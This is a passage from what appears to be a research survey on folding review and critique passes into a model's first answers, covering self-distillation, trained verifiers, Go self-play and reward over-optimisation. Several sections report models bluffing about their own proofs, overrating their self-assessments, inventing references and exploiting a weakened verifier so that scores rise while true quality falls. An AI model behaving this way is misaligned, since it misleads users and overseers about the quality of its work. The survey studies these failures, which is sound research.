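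The gain also depended on the form of the check. In the full version, one model call infers the question from the solution alone, and another compares this guess with the real question. Further calls check the facts and logic, then whether the answer is correct. Each check runs five times, and a single negative judgment is enough to reject the solution. With eight solutions per question, this filter raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on two mathematics competitions by 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 points when the only check was to ask five times whether the solution was correct. The full filter also added 5.6 points in science and 4.2 in programming.

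A strict filter needs many drafts. When the model wrote only a few solutions per question, the strictest setting could leave too little to train on. The quality of the model also matters. The smallest one, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved on average in all three fields but scored slightly lower on one of the two science tests. Lee and Liang warn that a model trained on its own judgments may reinforce its systematic mistakes and become more confident in flawed reasoning.

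### Procedures a model can learn to skip

In an earlier study, *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu, Xu and colleagues examined which kinds of multi-step work can be trained in this way. The terms come from psychology, where System 1 is quick, automatic thought and System 2 is slow, deliberate thought. The researchers had a model carry out a slow procedure on questions without known answers. They used agreement between runs in place of a verifier, keeping only the results that stayed the same when they repeated or varied the run. They then trained the model to give the final result directly.

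The model could learn to skip several procedures: rephrasing an unclear question before answering it, rewriting a prompt to remove irrelevant or biased remarks, and judging an answer by scoring it separately on several criteria and merging the scores. But it did not learn to skip step-by-step reasoning on school mathematics problems. A model trained to state only the final number remained far less accurate than one that wrote out its working.

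This fits the theoretical limit on computation in which each step depends on the one before. Salas's result is consistent with that limit, even though planning also takes many steps, because a plan is itself a list of steps and the trained model can still work through the puzzle as it writes. A model can't do this when it has to state a single number at once.

### Critiques in training, none in use

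A model can often correct its answer when given a critique. The question is how to get it to write the corrected version before it receives one.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues used the most direct method. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. After each answer, they asked the model to criticise what it had written using one of sixteen written principles, picked at random. The model then rewrote the answer, and could repeat the cycle with another principle. Bai and colleagues trained a model on the original requests paired with the rewritten answers, leaving out the critiques and mixing in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and these comparisons supplied the reward for further training.

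The written critiques were not always necessary. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, leaving them out made small models' revisions more harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models.

Training a model to copy revised answers works well if the revisions are good, but the model also copies any that are worse than the originals. In their work on text feedback, Song and colleagues use reinforcement learning to weigh each revision by its result. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a reward such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever got a higher reward than usual.

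The student is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the critic is a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion. The critic writes up to 200 words about each first answer. The instructions for the second attempt require a fresh solution that mentions neither the critique nor the first answer, so that it can serve as an example of a first answer.

What Song and colleagues want to maximise is the average reward of first answers:

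J(π) = average of R(x, y), over questions x and over answers y that the model π writes when it sees only x

Ordinary multi-turn training maximises the sum of the rewards for the first and second answers. The model can raise that sum just by getting better at following critiques. This objective also doesn't use the critique to identify what the first answer should have been.

### Training the first answer on the second

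Self-distillation closes this gap. If y′ is a second answer, written after a critique, each training step changes its probability as a response to the question alone:

change in the weights ∝ (R(x, y′) − b) × ∇ log π(y′ | x)

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make y′ more likely when the model is given only x. The baseline b represents the usual reward. The model becomes more likely to write y′ if the reward for y′ was above b, and less likely if it was below.

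The choice of baseline matters. The baseline is commonly the average reward of a group of second answers to the same question. Suppose a group has eight answers and all are correct. Each has a reward of 1 and the average is 1, so R − b is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing, even if every first answer was wrong. This happens most often on the questions where the critic is most successful. If each second answer has a 95% chance of being correct, all eight are correct 66% of the time.

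Song and colleagues instead use the average reward of the first answers as b. If two of the eight first answers are correct and all eight second answers are correct, b is 0.25 and each second answer gets a weight of 0.75. A wrong second answer would get −0.25. As the first answers improve, b rises and the weight on correct second answers shrinks, reaching zero only when all the first answers are correct and there is nothing left to learn from them.

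The second answers come from a model that has seen a critique, so they are a biased sample of what it would write without one. An exact calculation would correct for this by multiplying each training step by a ratio, the probability of the second answer without the critique divided by its probability with it. Small differences at each word compound over a long answer. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, the logarithm of this ratio averaged about 142, a factor of more than 10^61. With ratios this large, a few answers would outweigh all the others. Limiting the ratio to a narrow range still made training unstable, so Song and colleagues left the correction out and accepted the bias.

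They also tested simpler versions on logic puzzles and mathematics. Their method did better than both the common baseline and training only on correct second answers. The latter, like training on accepted drafts, ignores failed attempts. The content of the critique also mattered. Self-distillation worked much less well when the student learned only whether its first answer was correct.

### Learning to predict the critique

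Song and colleagues' other method trains the student to write the critique. It receives a question and its own answer, and has to predict, word by word, what the critic wrote. The training combines this with ordinary multi-turn rewards:

maximise (total reward over both answers) − λ × (average of −log π(c | x, y))

Here c is the critique, and λ sets how much the prediction counts.

Predicting critiques can improve answers partly because rewards can be very rare. In one puzzle, the student has to find the distance from each cell in a grid of ones and zeros to the nearest zero. Before training, it solved about one in a thousand, so it rarely earned a reward, but every failed attempt still came with a critique. Song and colleagues prove, for a simplified model early in training, that predicting critiques can change parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards would leave almost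 unchanged. The evidence that this improves answers comes from the experiments, not the proof.

The table gives the scores for first answers without a critique. The first five rows are percentages of correct answers, and the two writing scores are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Multi-turn training | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
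| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Grid distances | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, both new methods more than doubled the score that ordinary reinforcement learning reached. Multi-turn training raised the score for first answers from 5.8% in the untrained model to 35.2%. But ordinary training without critiques did the same, so the critiques seem to have added nothing to the first answer. The grid puzzle is an exception, where multi-turn training reached 95% and ordinary training 12.5%.

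The gains in mathematics were much smaller. The 2024 AIME test has 30 questions, so a rise from 5.8% to 8.8% means solving less than one more question on average. The training and test puzzles came from the same generating program, while the competition problems differed more from the training problems. Song and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the difference in gains.

On stories, Feedback Descent did almost as well as self-distillation and is much simpler. It uses critiques to rewrite the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. It raised the LitBench score from 4.20 to 8.25, 88% of the improvement from self-distillation. Apparently, most of the critic's feedback on stories could be written as a set of instructions. The same method had no effect on the logic puzzles and slightly lowered the WritingBench score. Other models judged the writing in LitBench and WritingBench, so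 the scores may not reflect readers' preferences.

The critiques sometimes contained much of the solution. When the student claimed that a shortest-path puzzle had no route, the critic gave the whole route, square by square. In a mathematics problem with a mistake in the final addition, the critic supplied the correct sum. Such help can be valuable in training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the student had got stuck answering "infeasible" to every path puzzle, and the critiques broke that habit. But some of the improvement may come from having a teacher nearly thirty times the student's size. The main comparison does not include a student trained directly on the larger model's solutions, so it does not show how much the critiques themselves contribute. A developer whose best model is already the generator would have to rely on a critic of equal or lesser ability.

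### Other ways to train with a critique

*Critique-Guided Distillation* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared training on critiques with plain copying of a stronger model. A 70-billion-parameter teacher criticised and then corrected the answers of an 8-billion-parameter student. One version of the student learned to produce the corrected answer from the question alone, and another from the question, its own first answer and the critique. The student's average score on five sets of mathematics problems was 41.3% before training, 43.7% with plain copying and 46.9% with critiques.

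The paper's headline result is a 17.5-point gain on the AMC 2023 competition, but this is relative to training on the original dataset's answers, which made the student worse. Compared with training the student to copy the same teacher's corrected answers, the gain was 10 points, or about four questions if the test has 40, as the scores suggest. The method's logic also has a gap, because it trains the student to answer well when a critique is in the prompt, and any improvement without a critique has to carry over from that training. Song and colleagues' results with multi-turn training show that such carryover isn't guaranteed.

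Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also tested an older method that trains a model only to write critiques. Training on critiques from GPT-4o lowered the student's score on an instruction-following test from about 77% to 56%. Song and colleagues similarly train the student to predict critiques, but they also reward good answers, which probably keeps it from losing its ability to answer.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside critic and needs only the correct final answer to each training question. The model first learns to revise its own answers. If an answer is wrong, the researchers add a sentence saying so and let the model start over. If it is right, they ask the model to rephrase the solution. They then train the model on the attempts that end correctly, including any failed first answer that came before a correct revision.

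Next, a frozen copy of this model acts as the teacher. It is given the student's answer and whether that answer was right, and at each word it assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The student learns to match these probabilities while seeing only the question. For wrong answers, the teacher's disagreements are concentrated on a small share of the words. These disagreements in effect mark where the answer went wrong, although the teacher was told only that it was wrong.

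Learning from revisions raised the average score on eight tests of mathematics and programming by 10.5 points for one model and 10.4 for another. Training only on correct first attempts, with a similar budget for generating answers, raised it by 4.5 and 5.6 points. This is the most direct comparison between copying accepted work and learning from revisions. Most of the gain came from the first stage, after which the models wrote very long answers full of visible self-correction. The second stage cut answer length by about half and raised accuracy slightly more.

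### Training compared with review

A developer who wants to drop a review pass needs to compare the trained model's first answers with the reviewed answers of the model it replaces. Comparing the trained model's first answers with its own reviewed answers also shows what review would still add. Three of the projects allow at least part of this analysis.

In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with a method close to self-distillation. If the generator draws three cups when asked for two, for example, a critic looks at the picture and writes a new prompt that stresses the correct number. The generator then learns to respond to the original prompt as it would to the new one. They measured the results with and without one round of critique and revision, both before and after training. The table below shows their figures alongside those of Song and colleagues,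 for the student that learned to predict critiques, and those of Lee and Liang. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Untrained, no review | Untrained, reviewed | Trained, no review | Trained, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (Song and colleagues) | 5.8 | 11.9 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| MATH500 (Song and colleagues) | 37.6 | 58.3 | 56.7 | 77.1 |
| AIME 2024 (Song and colleagues) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
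| GenEval, objects in a scene (Wu and colleagues) | 74.8 | 82.6 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| GenEval2, a newer version (Wu and colleagues) | 31.9 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
| Text inside images (Wu and colleagues) | 76.9 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.3 |
| AIME 2026, 4 billion parameters (Lee and Liang) | 59.3 | 68.0 | 69.3 | – |
| AIME 2026, 8 billion parameters (Lee and Liang) | 62.0 | 67.7 | 64.7 | – |

In half of the rows, the trained model's first answers beat the untrained model's answers after review. This is clearest on the logic puzzles, because the untrained student could make little use of a critique. On GenEval2, training recovered only about 30% of the improvement from review. The MATH500 result depends on which problems the student was trained on. With a different set, the trained student's first answers reached 63.6%, compared with 58.3% for the untrained student with a critique.

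For Lee and Liang, "reviewed" means that the model writes up to eight solutions to a test problem, checks them as in training and returns one that passes. This takes up to 168 calls to the model per problem, compared with one for the trained model. The trained model did better in five of six comparisons across three model sizes and two competitions, but most of the differences were under two points, which is less than one question on a 30-question test. The two methods seem about equal in accuracy, and the trained model takes much less computation to run.

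Review still improved the trained model in all six rows where anyone measured it, and its benefit shrank in only some of them. On GenEval, review added 7.8 points before training and 3.0 after, which fits the theory that a model gradually learns what its reviewer can teach. On MATH500 it added about 20 points both before and after training, and on the 2024 AIME problems its benefit rose from under 2 points to nearly 17. One explanation is that these students had also learned to use critiques better. Similarly, when He et al. told their model whether its answer to an AIME problem was correct and let it revise, accuracy rose by 1.1 points before training and 5.3 after.

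These reviewers had advantages that a reviewer in everyday use may lack. Song and colleagues' critic was much larger than the student, and He and colleagues gave the model a verdict based on the known answer, so a typical reviewer would probably add less. But each reviewer could send the work back only once, while a system such as Aletheia can go through several rounds. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how a trained model would compare with a long review by a reviewer of its own size.

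As in *Phantom Gains*, the averages hide some losses. Wu and colleagues grouped their prompts by how well the untrained generator had handled them. The large gains came from prompts it had handled badly, while scores on the easier ones fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100.

The language models in the 2025 and 2026 experiments have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models are likely to have. Larger models make fewer of the obvious mistakes that a simple critique can fix, so the gains may not carry over to them. It is also unclear whether every method suits models that reason at length before answering. Their reasoning contains false starts that turn out to be useful, and a teacher that treats these as errors may train the model to avoid them. In a preliminary test by He and colleagues, a related form of self-distillation made a model in thinking mode worse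 at competition mathematics.

Most of the tasks also have answers that a program can check. This makes the experiments easy to score, but they provide the least evidence about work that most needs a reviewer's judgment, such as a research summary or a program whose requirements nobody has fully written down. For stories and pictures, the researchers mostly used other models as judges. If those judges miss the same problems as the critic, a trained model could repeat the critic's mistakes and still score higher.

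## Comparisons with and without a checker after training

Several other projects have tested a trained generator both alone and with its checker running. In these too, the checker usually still improves the results. The size of the improvement depends mainly on how good the checker is and how many errors the generator still makes.

### A Go program trained on its own search

An early example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search then plays out promising moves several turns ahead and uses the network to assess the resulting positions. It returns most often to the moves that turn out well, and each move's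 share of the visits becomes its improved probability. The search examines the network's first choice and often replaces it, much as a review pass does with a draft.

DeepMind trained the network to give the search's answer without searching. The program played against itself, and training adjusted the network to reduce this quantity, plus a small penalty on large weights:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

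Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, π(a) is the search's probability and p(a) is the network's. The sum pulls the network's probabilities towards the search's. The improved network then guided the next searches, which produced better examples to learn from. The longest run lasted about 40 days and included 29 million games.

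Go programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The full program reached 5,185. The network alone, always playing its highest-probability move, reached 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

The network had still learned a great deal. Without looking ahead, it played nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion two years earlier, in 2015. AlphaGo Fan had a rating of 3,144 with its search running on 176 graphics processors.

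A fixed reviewer finds less to catch after each round of training, but AlphaGo Zero's search used the latest network, so it improved as the network did. The search also worked out the consequences of each specific position through long sequences of moves, which a network of fixed depth can only approximate. Some of the search's advantage probably came from extra thinking time, since the rated program had five seconds per move, compared with about 0.4 seconds in self-play. Go also has exact rules and an undisputed winner, while essay review has neither.

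### Teaching a verifier with the solution in view

Wu and Raghunathan ran a similar comparison with language models in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. Their verifier learned from a copy of itself that could see the correct solutions. In their main experiments, the generator and the verifier both started as Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They worked on mathematics problems for up to 20 rounds of critique and revision.

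Without training, the verifier gave later drafts increasingly high scores while their accuracy did not change. A developer who knows the right final answers can teach a verifier that a solution is wrong, but not where it goes wrong. Wu and Raghunathan's method relies on mistakes being easier to find with a correct solution at hand, because the verifier can compare the two solutions instead of solving the problem itself.

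They use the same model in two roles. The student sees the problem x and the generator's attempt y. The teacher sees these and also the reference solution y*. The student writes a verdict and a critique, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the ones the teacher would assign at that point. A second part of the training rewards correct verdicts:

loss = D(student given x and y, teacher given x, y and y*) + λ × (verdict loss)

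D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets the weight of the verdicts. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

Having the student write its own critiques was important. When the researchers trained it to copy the teacher's critiques instead, the review loop did not improve. They suspect that a student trained this way has no experience of how to continue once it departs from the teacher's wording. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly.

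The tests used about 150 "hard" problems, which the untrained generator solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, and about 150 "hardest" ones, which it never solved in 32 attempts. The untrained generator solved 20.6% of the hard problems with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. A model four times its size solved 17.8% without review.

Both the verdicts and the critiques contributed to this. In one test, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones and varied only the comments. Compared with a bare message that the solution seemed incorrect, critiques from the untrained verifier raised accuracy on hard problems by 5.2 points, and critiques from the trained verifier raised it by another 3.2 points.

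The effect was larger on science questions. On the hardest of these, the generator scored 1.5% alone, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21% with a trained one. A model with 235 billion parameters scored 8% without review. But only the verifier had been trained on science problems and their solutions, so it may have supplied knowledge that the generator lacked. A test of what review adds after training needs a generator that has already been trained itself.

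### Training the generator inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan did this for mathematics. They first gave the generator ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. Then they trained it further inside the review loop, with critiques from the trained verifier, whose weights stayed fixed. The generator earned a reward only if its last answer was correct. This reward did not directly favour a good first answer, because the generator could earn it by relying on the critiques.

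First-pass accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Using the same amount of computation for additional ordinary training brought no gain. A plausible reason for the improvement is that critiques led the generator to correct answers on problems it almost never solved alone, which gave the training correct answers to reward.

The researchers also compared several ways of continuing the training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two sets of problems combined.

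| Further training | Alone | After 20 rounds of review | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 30.4 | 6.7 |
| Finishing half-written reference solutions | 29.1 | 38.5 | 9.4 |
| In the loop, reviewing its own work | 29.8 | 39.4 | 9.6 |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 | 12.1 |

One argument for dropping the review pass is that the trained generator's first answers (31.2%) are slightly better than the earlier generator's answers after 20 rounds of review (30.4%). The argument for keeping it is that the same trained generator reaches 43.3% with its verifier, and review now adds nearly twice as many points as it did for the earlier generator. Both comparisons are fair, but only the second measures what the team would lose by switching the verifier off.

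The first comparison also makes the training look somewhat more effective than it is. The earlier generator seems to have scored 30.4% when reviewing its own work, and Wu and Raghunathan found that it did clearly better with a trained verifier.

Review probably became more useful because the generator had practised using critiques. The earlier generator had trained only on first answers, and it gained more when the verifier selected from fresh drafts than when it revised its answers using critiques. For the untrained generator and the one trained in the loop, revision worked better than selecting from the same number of drafts.

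The choice of verifier during training made little difference to first answers. Without review, a generator that had checked its own work during training scored 29.8%, 1.4 points below one trained with the special verifier. With review, the difference was 3.9 points. A team that plans to drop the check may therefore have little reason to build a better verifier first.

The trained verifier also accepted three to five times as many correct solutions as an untrained verifier when both accepted the same share of solutions. However, these results come from problems that the researchers chose for their difficulty, and more than half of the answers were still wrong after 20 rounds. When the generator is usually right, a reviewer has fewer errors to find and more correct answers that it could make worse.

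### Stronger generators

*Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to criticise and revise their own answers, then tested both on the same problems. Some of the 1,730 training examples showed only a direct answer. A stronger model wrote the critiques after being told whether each answer was right, so here too the teacher had information that the student would lack.

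On the 2024 AIME competition, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 57.3% on first answers to 62.7% after one round of self-review and 66.5% after three. The larger model started at 77.7%, reached 79.8% after one round and then stopped improving. It gained less partly because it had fewer errors to correct. The first round cut the smaller model's errors by about 13% and the larger model's by about 9%, net of any right answers changed to wrong ones. The larger model's gain of 2.1 points is less than one question on average.

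Training on critiques did not always clearly improve first answers. Xu and colleagues also trained both models on the same questions without critiques. On first answers to the AIME problems, the smaller model did about equally well either way (57.1% and 57.3%), while the larger one did better with critiques (77.7% versus 74.6%). On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the smaller model went from 24.2% to 33.3%. But before any training it had scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

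Much stronger models can still gain a lot when the problems are hard enough. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang tested three leading models of that year on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Choosing the best of 32 drafts gave accuracies of 21.4% for Grok-4, 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.1% for GPT-5. With repeated checking and revision, each model solved five of the six problems. The weakest model gained the most, but all three reached the same score, and six problems are too few to show how the benefit of checking varies among strong models. Since the baseline already chose from 32 drafts, most of the gain did not come from having many drafts.

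Whether review becomes less valuable as models improve depends partly on what people then ask the models to do. A given reviewer will usually find less to correct when a better generator is used for the same tasks, but the generator will make new errors if its users move on to harder problems.

### Separating the check from the reasoning

A reasoning model can do much of its checking before it answers, and more computation lets it check for longer. Google DeepMind's work on its Aletheia agent suggests that this helps only up to a point. Aletheia runs on Deep Think, a version of the company's Gemini model that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think increasing amounts of computation on the 30 problems of IMO-ProofBench Advanced, which are about as hard as those at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its scores rose substantially and then levelled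 off.

Aletheia, which adds a separate verifier and reviser to the same underlying model, scored 93% without outside tools when experts graded its proofs. This was higher than Deep Think's score at every amount of computation tested. Aletheia admitted failure on one of the 30 problems instead of returning a solution, which accounted for nearly half of the marks it lost, and it scored 96% on the other 29.

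It also beat Deep Think at every level on the PhD-level exercises, where it declined to answer more than 40% of the problems and solved roughly half. Deep Think has no such separate step for withholding doubtful work.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a separate check may help because the model has learned to bluff, or because its long working lends misleading support to its solution. The remedy depends on the cause. If the working misleads the model, the verifier should see the solution without it, which requires a fresh call. If the model has learned to bluff, a different reward might train it to check its own work honestly in a single response. The Aletheia experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the agent changed the prompts, the visible working and the number of attempts at the same time.

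Aletheia also needed information from outside the model, because without a search tool the model often invented references. Internet access alone did not solve this, but extensive training in using search greatly reduced the number of made-up titles and authors. The remaining mistakes were subtler. In one case, the model cited a real paper for a "classical result" that the paper did not contain, an error that a reviewer would have missed by looking up only the title.

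### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried changing the reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their generator tended to declare its own proofs correct when it wrote and assessed them in one response, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could repair those flaws once the verifier had pointed them out.

Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while citing faults that did not exist, so the researchers also trained the model to judge whether the faults described in a critique exist and justify the score. They call this meta-verification.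 By this measure, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores.

The generator then had to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. If the response was in the required format, its reward was:

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score for it, and m is the quality of the generator's written assessment. A perfect proof with a good assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless and explains the faults well, and nothing if the generator gives it a perfect score. The generator therefore no longer loses by accurately rating a bad proof, but it still earns much more for a good one.

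This reward does not teach caution, though. Suppose the generator cannot improve a proof and believes it has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless. If the written assessment is equally good whichever score the generator claims, claiming a perfect score earns an average of 0.6 on the self-scoring part, compared with 0.5 for the middle score and 0.4 for zero. The generator therefore does best by claiming perfection whenever the proof is more likely right than wrong. A user who needs near certainty would need more than this single self-assessment.

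Extra rounds of checking still helped after this training. Shao and colleagues tested the generator on 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, running it 32 times on each. First attempts scored 0.15 on average, and letting the generator review and revise its proof up to seven times raised the average to 0.27. Counting only the run that the generator itself scored highest on each problem, the average was 0.26 for first attempts and 0.42 with revision. The model had thus learned to recognise its better proofs, although it could not write them reliably.

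Some of the gain from revision came from the extra room each new round gave the generator. It often detected that a proof was faulty but ran out of space to fix it in a single response. DeepSeek's own verifier scored the proofs by majority vote over 32 evaluations, so a flawed proof would count as a success if the verifier consistently missed the flaw.

For the hardest problems, the same model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the critiques, repeating this for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

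Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks is a strict test for errors that the model sometimes detects. If each check has a 10% chance of detecting a given flaw, independently of the others, the flawed proof has about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. An error that the model never detects will pass however many times the same model checks the proof. The requirement also rejects many correct proofs. If each check independently rejects a correct proof 1% of the time, only about 53% of correct proofs will pass all 64.

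Shao and colleagues report that every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all the checks, and that on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work. Users would therefore have had a good idea of which proofs to trust. But according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*, DeepSeek's system scored 61.9% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, where Aletheia scored 93%. This gap does not show that Aletheia's way of checking is better, because the two systems use different underlying models. DeepSeek's score does suggest that a model trained to judge itself can still be far from reliable on difficult proofs, even with thousands of checks per problem.

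### The same model or a different one

A second model may have different blind spots from the generator, but it also has to be good at checking. Wu and Raghunathan's experiments suggest that training matters more than size. Before training, verifiers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters helped the 8-billion-parameter generator no more than checking its own work did. After training, the generator scored 26.4% on the hard problems with the 4-billion-parameter verifier and 27.4% with a verifier of its own size. Even the trained 1.7-billion-parameter verifier did about as well as the untrained 8-billion-parameter model (21.7% and 20.6%).

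Developers who assume that the reviewer must be as large as the generator will overestimate how much they could save by dropping the separate check.

Handing the work to another copy of the model can make checking slightly worse. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the generator checked its own answers a little better than the original Qwen3-8B did. The original may be a more independent reviewer, but the generator had presumably become better at mathematics, which helped it recognise mistakes too.

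These experiments varied the verifier's size and training, but all the models came from one family and probably behave alike in many ways. The results therefore provide little evidence about two equally strong models from different developers, where there is more reason to expect independent blind spots. A team could compare reviewers on its own work by taking answers that the generator's self-check accepted, having experts find the wrong ones, and counting how many each reviewer catches. Using only accepted answers matters because a reviewer that catches many of the generator's errors overall may catch few of those that the self-check misses.

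### Rechecks inside the reasoning

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and go back over a step, but Kang and colleagues found that this rarely changes an answer once the model has one. Xu and colleagues' *Double-Checker* experiments also suggest that such rechecks are a poor substitute for a review pass. Before their special training, both models already re-examined steps while reasoning. Yet when asked to criticise a finished solution, the smaller one never produced an informative critique, and the larger one did so in 8.5% of cases. Their AIME scores rose by only 1.6 and 0.8 points.

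After training, the smaller model used about 13,500 tokens on a first answer and only 4,600 on a separate first round of self-review, which raised its AIME score by 5.4 points. The model reviewed only a summary of its solution, because the full reasoning would have taken up too much space. Leaving out the full reasoning may have helped if long reasoning can mislead a model, but Xu and colleagues did not test the same model with it included.

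Counting visible corrections can also miss checking that a model doesn't write out. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted a false step, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's reasoning and let it continue. On school-level word problems, three models from DeepSeek's R1 series corrected the mistake in their written reasoning less than 6% of the time. In 55% to 78% of cases, they carried the mistake through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right answer. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake within its reasoning more often, 42.7% of the time on these problems and 81.9% on a harder set. The silent corrections also occurred on newly written problems, so the models were not just recalling published answers.

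Models were far worse at recovering from their own mistakes than from planted ones. In ordinary runs, without planted errors, no model reached a right answer through wrong reasoning more than 1.9% of the time. Even the model that did so most often recovered in only about one in nine of the runs in which its reasoning had gone wrong. Some of the difference arises because planted errors usually fall in problems the model can solve, while its own errors cluster in problems it can't. But the result is still a warning against testing a self-check with artificial mistakes, since a model that reliably notices someone else's bad arithmetic may accept its own errors.

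Phan and colleagues traced the silent corrections to a pattern in the models' internal activity. They averaged this activity over answers in which a model had recovered from a planted error and over answers that followed sound reasoning, then took the difference. Adding this difference to a model's activity while it worked made it better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made it worse. When they made the models reason for longer, adding it also led to more correct solutions. None of this required further training, so the models already had some unused ability to check their work.

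## Experiments on what training does to the reviewer

Training a generator against a reviewer can make the reviewer's verdicts weaker evidence of correctness, even if the reviewer never changes. As the earlier calculation with blind-spot errors showed, mistakes that the reviewer accepts get the same reward as correct work, so the generator makes more of them.

In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To detect over-optimisation, researchers need a second measure of quality that is not used in training. They have used people, exact programs, larger models and panels of models, and each experiment can be only as reliable as the second measure it uses.

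The clearest result comes from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), in which a model learned to explain which features had determined a decision, and a program could score each explanation exactly. The model's true score, as measured by that program, was 0.731 at the start. After 150 training steps with the exact program as the reward, it averaged 0.871 over two runs. With a weakened verifier as the reward, the true score fell to 0.667, but the weakened verifier scored it at 0.940. A developer who saw only the scores used in training would have chosen the worse model.

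### The curve of score against quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted the curve that later work builds on. They studied reward models, which are reviewers that learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to give any answer a numerical score. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compared the answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a generator's answers for a small reward model's score and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

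The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised generator and the original one. The gain in the gold score, R, closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n sampling, the curve is a parabola. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on experiments that selected from up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

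Random errors alone would not make the gold score fall like this. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then, on average, be only 1 point above average in true quality, because the other point is error. The score overstates the improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. A falling gold score suggests that the reward model consistently overrates some kinds of answers.

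Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but over-optimised no more. A penalty for moving away from the original generator, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping training early.

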